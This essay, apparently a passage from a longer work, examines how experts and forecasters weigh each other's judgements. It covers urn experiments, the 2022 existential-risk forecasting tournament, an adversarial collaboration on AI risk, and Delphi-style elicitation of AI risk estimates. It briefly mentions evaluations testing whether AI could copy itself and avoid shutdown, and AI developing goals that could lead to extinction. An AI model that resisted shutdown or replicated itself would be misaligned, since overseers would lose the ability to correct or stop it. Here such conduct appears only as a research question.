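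This is probably because people make different mistakes when they weigh up a lot of evidence, so seven other guesses are a rough check on one's own counting. As with the two meteorologists earlier, a colleague's estimate can be useful even if she has seen the same evidence.

The five-point advantage has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The people who saw only balls all came from just three sessions, so even that standard error is doubtful. Agranov and colleagues also cite a similar experiment with pairs of players that found no significant difference, so having only one other guess to copy may not help much.

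Seeing other people's guesses helped about half as much as seeing their evidence. People who saw others' guesses but not their balls were right 7.6 percentage points more often than people who saw only their own balls. People who saw everyone's balls were right another 7.8 points more often. When members could see each other's guesses but not each other's balls, groups of eight did no better than groups of four, even though they had twice as much evidence between them.

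### Can underrating peers help the group?

If following others hides private evidence, a group might gain from members who trust each other a little less than they should. In the reviewer example, an eleventh reviewer who reasons perfectly is right 84% of the time, because a cascade has usually started by then. If the first ten had announced their own test results, an eleventh who used them all would be right 92% of the time. But each of the first ten would then be right only 70% of the time, and most of them could have done better by following the others.

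Arieli and colleagues prove that mild underrating can produce a similar benefit. They study an endless line of people who each receive a private signal, see all the earlier choices and choose between two answers. In their model, signals can be arbitrarily strong, but strong ones are rare. The chance that a signal alone would move someone from 50% to below a small probability q is roughly proportional to q^α. If α is 2, for example, signals that would move someone below 1% are about 100 times rarer than signals that would move them below 10%.

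People in the model understand their own signals but may be wrong about α for everyone else. If they think it is higher than it is, they underrate their peers, because they think strong evidence is rarer among them. The outcome depends on the size of the error:

| Believed α minus true α | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (people overrate their peers) | everyone may eventually settle on the wrong answer |
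| Between 0 and 1 (mild underrating) | on average, only a finite number of people choose wrongly |
| 1 or more (severe underrating) | people never settle on either answer |

When α is 2, underrating is mild if people think the factor of 100 is somewhere between 100 and 1,000. With α at 2, people with correct beliefs would all eventually choose the right answer, but the average number of wrong choices before then would be infinite. Mild underrating makes it more likely that someone with strong evidence will break a wrong consensus, but if underrating is severe, people keep breaking correct ones too.

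The theorem doesn't justify the neglect in the experiments. It concerns an endless line of people and their beliefs about very strong signals, so we can't tell whether the underweighting that Weizsäcker found would count as mild. The person who underrates her peers also does worse herself, and only those who come later benefit. Most importantly, they benefit because her choices reveal more of her private evidence. Experts who state precise probabilities already reveal much of their evidence, and they can reveal the rest by explaining their reasons, without underrating anyone.

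### Why both errors can occur at once

The experiments on neglect and on double-counting don't contradict each other, because they mostly test different things and the same person could easily make both mistakes. In the Conlon experiments, a participant weighed her own draws against a partner's separate draws and gave the partner's too little weight. In Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, none of the numbers was the participant's own, and she had to notice that they overlapped.

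A person can give every colleague too little weight and still be swayed too much by evidence that several of them share. Suppose she puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% and then hears from four colleagues. Three have read the same worrying report, which should triple the odds. The fourth has run her own tests, whose results should divide the odds by three. The report and the tests cancel out, so the listener should stay at 10%. But if she gives each colleague half the proper weight and treats all four as independent, she counts the report one and a half times and the tests only half, and ends at 25%.

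If someone gives each opinion a fraction w of its proper weight, they will overcount a source once more than 1/w people repeat it. If w is one third, four people are enough. Averaging everyone's probabilities doesn't solve this, because evidence that everybody knows enters the average once per person. This is called the shared-information problem.

People can also give a peer's judgement too little weight when they don't consider who has heard whom, as happened with C's disagreement in the first experiment by Fränken and colleagues. If a forecaster still says 1% after listening carefully to worried safety researchers, that estimate may be stronger evidence than the same estimate from someone who hadn't heard them, for the same reason as Alice's repeated answer in the earlier card example.

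Overlap in the evidence behind experts' estimates of AI risk is hard to rule out. Hinton, Hubinger and Nanda have all given figures of around 10%, or at least 10%. Suppose for simplicity that they all said exactly 10% about the same event, and that a reader starts from 1%. She should move to 93% if each of them reached 10% from the same starting point on entirely separate evidence, but only to 10% if all three relied on the same evidence. News reports can add to the apparent agreement. Enke and Zimmermann compare their computer A to a press agency whose story appears in several newspapers. Similarly, a reader who sees Hubinger's figure in five newspapers has seen only one person's estimate.

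## Did experts converge when they argued about AI risk?

The laboratory experiments show how people treat each other's evidence when they have no views to defend, but people who have spent years thinking about AI risk usually do. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the LEAP panel, has twice asked people who disagree about the danger to argue with each other. Neither side changed its views much either time, but it is hard to say whether they should have.

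### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. Over four stages, participants refined their own forecasts while working in teams, and each team wrote up its members' main arguments. Because nobody could score the long-range questions directly, the institute paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope was that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good shared predictions.

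By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. For an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the AI experts' was several times higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians for extinction from any cause of 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. It also reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

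The two groups agreed more about what to do. In surveys before and after the tournament, both gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks and of 100 extra researchers. A funder with a little extra money might therefore not have needed to decide which group was right.

### Eight weeks on AI alone

The tournament covered dozens of questions, so the institute ran a smaller project on AI risk in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The full report is *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The researchers chose 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. Their main task was to find *cruxes*, questions whose answers would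 change people's estimates of the risk.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | nine superforecasters and two experts | 11 experts |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

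All the figures in the last four rows are medians. The gap between the two groups' estimates of catastrophe shrank by a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimates. In log odds, where the sceptics' small increase counts for more, the gap shrank by 8%. Both figures probably overstate the discussion's effect, since *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that many participants did not attribute their changes to arguments they had heard during the project. The groups would have ended at about 12.5% if they had met at the average of their probabilities, or 1.8% if they had met at the average of their log odds.

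The sceptics were as confident as the concerned group that AI would outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100, but they expected humans to remain in charge for centuries afterwards. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

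### Why no single event would settle it

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics mostly found theoretical arguments unpersuasive but said that demonstrations of such abilities would make them more worried. The concerned group would be less worried if several more years passed without such a demonstration. Yet the researchers expected one of the top cruxes to close the gap by only about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between the median pair of participants.

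An invented example shows why a bigger effect is hard to find. A concerned expert puts the risk at 20%. She thinks such a finding is 60% likely, and would move to 26% if it happened and 11% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.12% thinks it is 20% likely, and would move to 0.4% or 0.05%. An onlooker who thinks the finding is 40% likely would expect a gap of 16.8 points after 2030, compared with 19.9 now. If the two experts agreed on how likely the finding was, an onlooker who shared their view would expect no change in the gap. Each person's estimate today is already the average of the estimates she expects to hold later, so an event can be expected to bring the two together only if they disagree about how likely it is.

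Participants in the earlier tournament rarely disagreed in that way. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the people most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly closely on 45 shorter-run indicators. In the collaboration, too, the economic effects of AI and progress in many of its abilities were weak cruxes. An event can also move both people in the right direction and still widen the gap between them. In the example, a finding of dangerous abilities would leave the pair 25.6 points apart.

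The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and power-seeking AI systems. Answering one group's questions might therefore not change the other's views.

### Did they neglect each other's judgement?

Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 5% chance that the concerned group's way of thinking is right, and that the probability of catastrophe is therefore 20%. Her own estimate must then be at least 1%. If her estimate is 0.12%, she can give the group at most a 0.6% chance of being right, even if she thinks catastrophe is impossible on her own view. That is a very low chance to give 11 experts after working with them for eight weeks.

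The concerned group's final estimate is easier to defend. Someone whose own impression is 25%, and who gives the sceptics a one-in-five chance of being right, should estimate about 20%, which was the group's final median. But someone who treated the sceptics as equals would give them a much higher chance than one in five.

This calculation is the best evidence of neglect in either study, but it has an obvious weakness. The sceptic may think that the other side could be only partly right, and that the correct figure might then be 2% rather than 20%. She could give them a 5% chance of being partly right and still have an estimate close to 0.1%. Some sceptics may also have changed their estimates a lot without changing the median.

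A commenter on *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* drew the opposite lesson from the same numbers. He wrote that if an argument fails to move clever people with good forecasting records, that is a strong sign that the argument is not good enough. He would have felt differently if the superforecasters had raised their estimates to even 1% or 2%. His point is fair, but it assumes that the superforecasters gave the argument its proper weight, which is what we are trying to find out.

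**Different priors.** The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived, as when many large mammals died out after humans reached most continents. *Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan, 2018) uses a mathematical model to show that two people who simplify a complicated problem and start from different priors may disagree forever, even if they see the same unambiguous evidence.

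The tournament data provide some support for this explanation. People who gave higher probabilities for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for pandemics and nuclear war. We wouldn't expect this pattern if the experts' higher figures came only from what they knew about AI. It fits better with people differing in how dangerous they think the world is, or in how readily they accept that the future could be very different from the past.

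But a difference in priors doesn't by itself justify ignoring the other side. Neither group can show that its reference class is right, and anyone unsure which to use should give some weight to both. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% seems to require near certainty that the analogy with extinct mammals is the wrong starting point.

The institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned experts. Anyone whom ordinary arguments could easily move to 5%, from either 0.1% or 25%, would probably have moved before 2023 and not have qualified, so the two groups may have been unusually hard to persuade. A contributor to a discussion on Astral Codex Ten claimed to know at least ten other superforecasters who were very concerned about AI risk, so the nine who took part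 can't be taken to represent all superforecasters.

The tournament's groups were less extreme but still lopsided. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Like people who go into AI safety work, many of the experts probably joined their field because they were already worried. Commenters on the institute's announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the experts who left had different views from those who stayed, the difference between the starting and final medians would partly reflect who left, as well as any changes of mind.

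Selection explains why the groups began so far apart, and perhaps why they were stubborn. It cannot tell us whether the stubbornness was reasonable.

Thin engagement was a real problem in the tournament. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, wrote that discussion reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, although the persuasion stages went on for nearly three months. The organisers had asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions each, but he would have preferred a few central ones. Another participant recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time he had forgotten the subject. A third participant said that only about one in three people in his group took part in the discussion.

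The adversarial collaboration removed most of these obstacles, but the groups still barely converged. Participants each worked for between 25 and 100 hours, with a median of 80, and the researchers judged that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. One reader disagreed in part. The concerned group's summary of its own position began with the point that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely, and the sceptics' summary of that position left this out. The point is important, and the sceptics may have missed it, but one overlooked point is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold after that much work.

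**Doubts about the other side's expertise.** The superforecasters had proved their skill mostly on questions with horizons of up to two years, and an AI expert could reasonably doubt that it extends to 2100. Some participants doubted that the superforecasters had this skill at all. One wrote that a member of his team thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Some teams noted that AI experts had a record of predicting progress that did not come. McCluskey saw little evidence that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't.

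People may stick to their estimates because they have a poor opinion of the other side, or they may have that opinion just because they disagree. In the London experiment by De Filippis and colleagues, people doubted a predecessor because their own evidence contradicted his answer, and so counted that evidence twice. The same could easily happen to a superforecaster who hears an expert say 20%. Ruling this out would have required asking participants to rate the other side's competence before they learned its estimates.

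The case for AI risk had been in print for years, and the tournament's question notes listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. Participants may therefore have taken other people's opinions into account before they gave their first answer. If so, the later changes in their estimates would understate how much their peers had influenced them.

Most of the sceptics' arguments can't have been new to the concerned experts in particular, which would explain why the arguments had little effect. It doesn't explain why seeing the other side's estimates also had so little effect. Two people who have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it should meet halfway, like the two meteorologists who read the same weather data. If nobody had anything new to say, the case for compromise was stronger, unless each side thought itself the better judge.

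Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the tournament, favour an explanation close to neglect. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, they argue that the lack of movement is easier to explain if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views than if they were careful Bayesians. On this account, participants did so more freely on questions where they could never be embarrassed by a bad score. The paper points out that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The same people overestimated how high other participants' long-range forecasts would be.

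Both findings fit that account, but each could have another explanation. A person who thinks the danger will come from much more capable systems will give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. And someone whose friends and colleagues are nearly all worried will expect strangers to be worried too, even without looking for confirmation. The second finding suggests one way that forecasters could neglect their peers. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the others' estimates are close to her own will see little need to move towards them.

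One result of the adversarial collaboration counts against the idea that participants ignored their peers. Among the events that could change participants' minds, one of the most informative for both groups was whether their peers would revise their own estimates over time. Participants expected to learn from such revisions, as a Bayesian would if the revisions reflected new evidence, even though they had learned little from hearing the other side's existing views.

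Experts' stubbornness about their own views, their different starting points and the familiarity of the arguments could each explain the results, and probably all contributed. Shallow engagement is the only explanation that seems to fit both studies poorly.

### Experts in other fields

Disagreements about AI risk are unusual in that nobody can settle them by experiment, so it is useful to know whether experts change their minds in fields where experiments can settle disputes. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether scientists changed their minds after running joint studies with their opponents. They rarely abandoned their original theories, but about 34% reported that someone had changed their view. Another 24% reported no change, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, for instance that the studies had shown when each side's intuition held.

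A quarter of these scientists reported no change, even though they had new data, which the participants in the AI project mostly lacked. But the scientists were describing themselves and their opponents from memory, and some had good reasons not to change their minds. Those who kept their beliefs often said that the evidence for their hypothesis was strong.

A field experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues, *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, does not rely on memory. Faculty members at American medical schools scored early-stage research proposals, then saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers and could change their own. The researchers had made up the other scores so they could vary them. Very highly cited reviewers changed their scores less often than the rest, women changed theirs more often than men, and reviewers seldom raised a very low score.

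The reviewers were anonymous to one another, so politeness and rank can't explain much of this. A highly cited scientist may be right to trust her own judgement more, but the experiment can't show how much weight she should have given the other scores, because they were artificial and nobody knew how good the proposals really were. It does show that trained experts differ in how readily they revise their scores, and this seems to depend on who they are as well as on what they hear. If sceptics of AI risk resemble reviewers who have given a very low score, we would expect them to be slow to raise their estimates.

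### What data would tell the explanations apart?

The two studies mostly recorded what people believed and how they argued. Researchers would need to change one thing at a time to tell the explanations apart.

| Suspected cause | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Neglect of peers | a finding moves people less when somebody else gathered it, even if they can check it themselves |
| Different priors | people differ just as much when asked for a base rate before any discussion of AI |
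| Opposed selection | experts and superforecasters chosen at random move more than those chosen for disagreeing |
| Thin engagement | people whom the researchers assign to longer discussions move more |
| Doubts about expertise | people move more after seeing the other side's record on resolved questions |
| Arguments already known | unpublished results move people, but another round of the same arguments does not |

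Testing for neglect requires evidence whose quality doesn't depend on who found it. Otherwise, a sceptic who discounts a safety researcher's report may just doubt that the researcher ran the test properly. Researchers could repeat the urn experiment with evidence that people care about by having members of both groups run identical tests on an AI model, swap results, and see whether they give more weight to their own.

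Asking everyone for both an independent impression and a final estimate would also help. A sceptic whose final estimate is 0.12% has given her opponents some weight if her impression was 0.01%, but none if it was also 0.12%.

Some of the necessary data already exists in the data package for the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains participants' anonymised answers, including how they expected to revise their estimates if particular events happened. When the questions resolve in 2030, researchers could ask the same people again. Suppose a sceptic said in 2023 that a METR finding of dangerous abilities would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1%. If METR reports that finding and her estimate stays at 0.1%, her prior can't be the reason, because she had already taken it into account when she made the prediction.

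### How their forecasts have scored

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. On AI they were not. Both groups underestimated its progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

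| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four events all depended on whether language models would improve faster than people expected in 2022. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by a factor of about 3. If they had been independent, the factor would have been about 65. A factor of 3 is modest evidence, so a superforecaster who distrusted AI experts because of their past overoptimism should now distrust them somewhat less.

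On the climate questions, however, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be captured from the air, and the experts were again further off. Perhaps specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, and AI happened to change rapidly.

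Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or one that assumed no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was slightly better than assuming no change but not better than extending the trend. Combining forecasts could therefore be useful even when the forecasters had not converged.

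The Forecasting Research Institute found no evidence that the experts are more likely to be right about extinction. Across participants, the correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. There is no sign of a strong relationship in either direction, but the accuracy scores may be too noisy to reveal a weak one, because they are based on only 38 questions, many of them about unlikely events that did not happen.

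Faster progress also bears less directly on the risk than it might seem. A survey after the tournament asked people to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. Under that assumption, the median probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts, the same as in the tournament. The medians for extinction caused by AI, without the assumption, were lower, at 0.225% and 2%, but the whole difference could come from the change in wording from extinction caused by AI to extinction in general.

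The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave their answers in the spring of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and already expected very capable AI this century. Learning that it will come sooner than they expected gives them some reason to raise their estimates of risk by 2100, because there would be more time for something to go wrong. But it doesn't weaken their main reasons for optimism, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

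Members of a later panel, LEAP, have raised their expectations of AI. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* compares the same members' answers in the panel's first and eighth waves. In the first wave, superforecasters most often expected AI to be "the technology of the decade". By the eighth, their most common answer was "the technology of the century", and the share of experts who thought this most likely had risen from 38% to 53%. The comparison doesn't show whether the panel's members were responding to progress in AI or to one another, or whether the people who argued in 2022 and 2023 have also changed their views.

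More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, but they won't test the two groups equally. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. If he has, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he hasn't, the superforecasters will have given it less than 1.1 times the probability that the experts did.

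## Which discussion procedures make people use their peers' judgements?

The participants in the persuasion tournament could read each other's forecasts and reasons for months, and most kept their own estimates. People who run expert panels try to do better by controlling what each member sees and when. The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire privately, the organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts answer again, sometimes for several rounds. The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a newer version that adds a discussion.

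A discussion procedure might improve the group's average answer, or it might lead each member to give colleagues' evidence the weight it deserves. These effects are easy to confuse, because the average can improve when people reread the question or look something up, even if they take no more notice of each other.

### Why each step is there

In the IDEA protocol, described by Hanea and colleagues, each expert first researches the question alone and gives a probability, with reasons, before seeing anyone else's answer. If she heard the others first, her answer might not reflect her own evidence, as happened to Chloe in the cascade example. The private answer also gives the organiser a record of her independent impression.

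Experts state the lowest and highest values they find plausible as well as a best estimate. Many researchers think the main benefit is that people think harder about the best estimate, but Hanea and colleagues say this needs more research.

Everyone then sees a chart of the group's estimates and the reasons for them, without names, so a junior analyst's 30% looks the same as a famous professor's. The reasons matter at least as much as the anonymity, because they can show whether several people are relying on the same evidence.

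In the discussion, members try to find out why their estimates differ, and they "consider the opposite" by looking for reasons the event might happen and reasons it might not. They don't have to agree. Often they discover that they understood the question differently, or that one of them knows something the others don't.

The experts then give a second estimate, again in private, so nobody has to admit a change of mind to the group or openly resist pressure to change it. Finally, the organiser combines the second estimates with a pooling formula. If the group had to agree on one number, the most stubborn member might have the most influence.

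Participants in a Delphi study usually don't talk to each other. This lets an organiser include hundreds of people in different time zones, but participants can't ask each other what they meant.

### Do second estimates improve?

These discussion procedures usually make estimates more accurate. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups were more accurate than the plain average of estimates from people who had not interacted, two in which they were less accurate and two in which they tied. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that discussion in the IDEA protocol makes answers more accurate.

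Hanea and colleagues say the second estimate deserves more trust because the experts have heard and challenged their peers and have also gone over their own evidence again. Reviewing the evidence again would help even someone who answered twice alone. To find out how much the peers contributed, researchers need a control group that answers twice without feedback.

Gains in *individual* accuracy are an especially poor guide. Suppose that n experts make independent errors with the same variance σ², and that each then moves a share w of the way to the group's average. The average stays exactly where it was, but each expert's expected squared error falls from σ² to

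σ²/n + (1 − w)²(1 − 1/n)σ².

If five experts have independent, unbiased errors with variance σ² and each moves halfway to the group mean, each expert's expected squared error falls to 0.4σ². A study that scored them individually would report that discussion had cut their squared errors by 60%, even though the pooled estimate was no more accurate.

The feedback can also leave out where each expert started. If two experts have both gone from 10% to 20% on separate evidence, a chart of only their current estimates would give them no reason to go higher. An organiser could fix this by asking experts for their priors before they see the evidence and adding those to the chart.

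Measuring neglect directly requires a task in which researchers know how much weight each person's evidence deserves. The nearest example is the round of the first Chennai experiment that combined a report with a discussion, much like the middle of the IDEA protocol. In that round, any neglect of the partner's draws was small enough to be due to chance, which is mildly encouraging, although people made too little use of both their own draws and their partner's. The rest of the evidence for Delphi and IDEA is about accuracy. It gives good reason to use them but doesn't show that they reduce neglect.

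### Two groups in one workshop

Researchers have now used these procedures in at least three studies of AI risk.

| Study | Experts | Estimates per question | How they exchanged views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware workshop, 2025 | nine, of whom seven stayed to the end | two | five-minute discussions in two separate groups |
| Ransomware study, December 2025 | nine | two | written reasons, then an online workshop |
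| Delphi study, June 2026 | 272 | up to three | charts and anonymous written reasons |

In the malware workshop, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried to turn AI test results into probabilities of harm. They told the experts that a criminal group without AI had a 25% chance of creating malware for an attack on a large company. They described five hacking challenges from Cybench, a set of tests for AI systems, and asked for each one what the group's chance would be if that was the hardest challenge its AI could solve. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise.

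The experts put the chance of success at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest challenges. The researchers went through the challenges in order of difficulty, and some participants felt this pushed them to raise their answer each time.

The paper publishes every individual answer, so we can check how much people changed their estimates. Of 29 pairs of first and second estimates, 10 were identical and another 12 differed by three percentage points or less. The largest revision, from 75% to 30% on the easiest challenge, probably corrected a misreading, since nobody else's first estimate was above 35%.

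The next table gives averages for the five experts who answered questions about every challenge, three in Group A and two in Group B. The first column shows how long the fastest human team took.

| Hardest challenge the AI can solve | Group A, first and second | Group B, first and second | Gap, first and second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.7%, 28.0% | 25.3%, 25.5% | 5.4, 2.5 |
| 42 minutes | 44.0%, 41.7% | 28.5%, 27.5% | 15.5, 14.2 |
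| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0%, 39.0% | 30.0%, 30.0% | 10.0, 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7%, 58.3% | 33.5%, 33.0% | 18.2, 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0%, 71.7% | 37.5%, 38.0% | 32.5, 33.7 |

On the four-hour challenge, discussion narrowed the range within Group A from 20 points to five but widened the gap between Group A and Group B from 18 points to 25. One member of Group A started at 40%, while the other two were at 55% and 60%, and moved up to 55%. That is a weight of advice of about 0.86, far above the 0.3 typical in experiments.

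Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that can solve hard problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that the challenges were tidy and isolated, whereas real malware work is messy. These arguments carried over from one challenge to the next, so even the "first" estimates were no longer independent. By the last challenge, an expert in Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to ask whether a challenge resembles a real network, rather than how hard it is.

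An organiser who had invited only Group A would have reported about 72% for the hardest challenge, and one who had invited only Group B would have reported 38%. With so few people, some of that difference is chance. But neither group heard the other's argument, and a third estimate after an exchange of arguments would have been easy to collect. The workshop shows that experts can give a lot of weight to the people in the room, but not whether they gave the right amount, since nobody knows the true probabilities.

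The disagreement matters less for some purposes. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop of 22 specialists, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that two risk models can differ greatly in their totals and still rank countermeasures in the same order. Both malware groups gave their highest estimates for the two hardest challenges. A regulator deciding which abilities to watch would therefore have reached the same answer using either group's estimates, but a regulator setting a limit on the risk would not.

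### Ransomware, with human and simulated experts

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turned the workshop's idea into a general method. Researchers choose a scenario, such as a ransomware attack, and divide it into parts that experts can estimate:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

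They estimate each part without AI, choose tests of AI ability relevant to it, and ask experts how the estimate would change for an AI that passed tests of a given difficulty. A computer simulation then combines the answers.

Multiplying the four parts together magnifies disagreement. If one expert thinks AI will multiply each part by 1.2 and another thinks it will multiply each by 1.8, the second expert's estimate is 50% higher for each part but about five times as high for the damage. An expert who ignores her colleagues a little on every part can therefore end up very far from them on the total.

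Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Human experts worked on only one, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine accepted. Each had to make up to 50 estimates twice, before and after a workshop where superforecasters questioned the experts about their reasons. Each run of the final simulation uses the answers of one expert picked at random, which amounts to a linear pool.

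An expert who is far from her colleagues has some reason to be less sure of herself, so if she isn't neglecting their judgements, she should give a wider range of plausible values. For each expert, the researchers calculated the correlation between the width of her ranges and her distance from the group's average. It varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts seem to have taken their disagreement with the group as a sign that they could be wrong, while at least one hardly did. But the measure relies on everyone having equal access to information, and a specialist with better evidence could rightly be both far from the average and confident.

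Some experts also seemed not to use all the information available to them. One apparently overlooked the figure for attackers without AI and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was only a third as high. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

The method's designers also tested whether a reviewer would accept bad numbers. They sent a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to check, including three they had falsified and backed with false reasons, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers aren't gullible, though only one person was tested. A reviewer who distrusted everybody would also have objected, so the result is evidence about whether reviewers neglect their peers' judgements only if he was also willing to accept the nine genuine estimates.

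Collecting human estimates on this scale takes weeks, so the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produce the estimates for the other eight scenarios. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary specialists, such as an attacker-for-hire who tests companies' defences, and collected an answer for each. On the scenario that humans had also estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human estimates produced an increase in total risk more than ten times higher than the simulated estimates did.

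Pooling the simulated experts' answers and running a second round did not noticeably improve the estimates, so the researchers used only one round. This is unsurprising, because five personas of one model share the same training and have little to learn from each other. They also agreed more closely than the humans did, but treating this as five separate confirmations would count one source five times. The researchers warn that the lower spread may come from a lack of diversity.

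By these estimates, AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

The largest of these studies, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method between September and November 2025. Experts from 37 countries distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for each risk they knew about. After each round, the researchers sent them histograms of the group's answers, summaries of the group's reasons, and the anonymous comments.

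The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were, and a 21% chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would. With practical and affordable countermeasures, both estimates fell to 12%. A financial loss of $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so these figures are not comparable with estimates of extinction risk.

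The main text doesn't show whether people used what they read, because it reports the final ratings but not how much anyone changed their ratings. The researchers have published the data, however. When experts rated who is vulnerable to each risk, they reached the study's standard of consensus for 81% of the items that they rated "extremely vulnerable" and 14% of those rated "moderately vulnerable", but they may have agreed about the extreme cases from the start. The researchers set no standard of consensus for the probabilities of harm, and the experts disagreed most about catastrophe.

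Two features of the study make any change in the estimates hard to interpret. To save people time, the researchers filled in each expert's previous answers in advance, so leaving an answer alone was easiest. Also, only 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds. Dropouts can shift a group's average and make the group look more united than it is. If five experts say 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 60%, and the expert who said 60% drops out, the average falls from 18.4% to 8% without anybody changing their mind.

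Researchers could still use the published answers from experts who completed every round to compare those who were far from the group in September with those who were close to it. Unusual first answers tend to be partly mistakes, which people correct whether or not they see anyone else's answers, so the comparison would have to allow for this. Randomly assigning some experts to receive no feedback would have solved that problem.

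### Should forecasters see everything?

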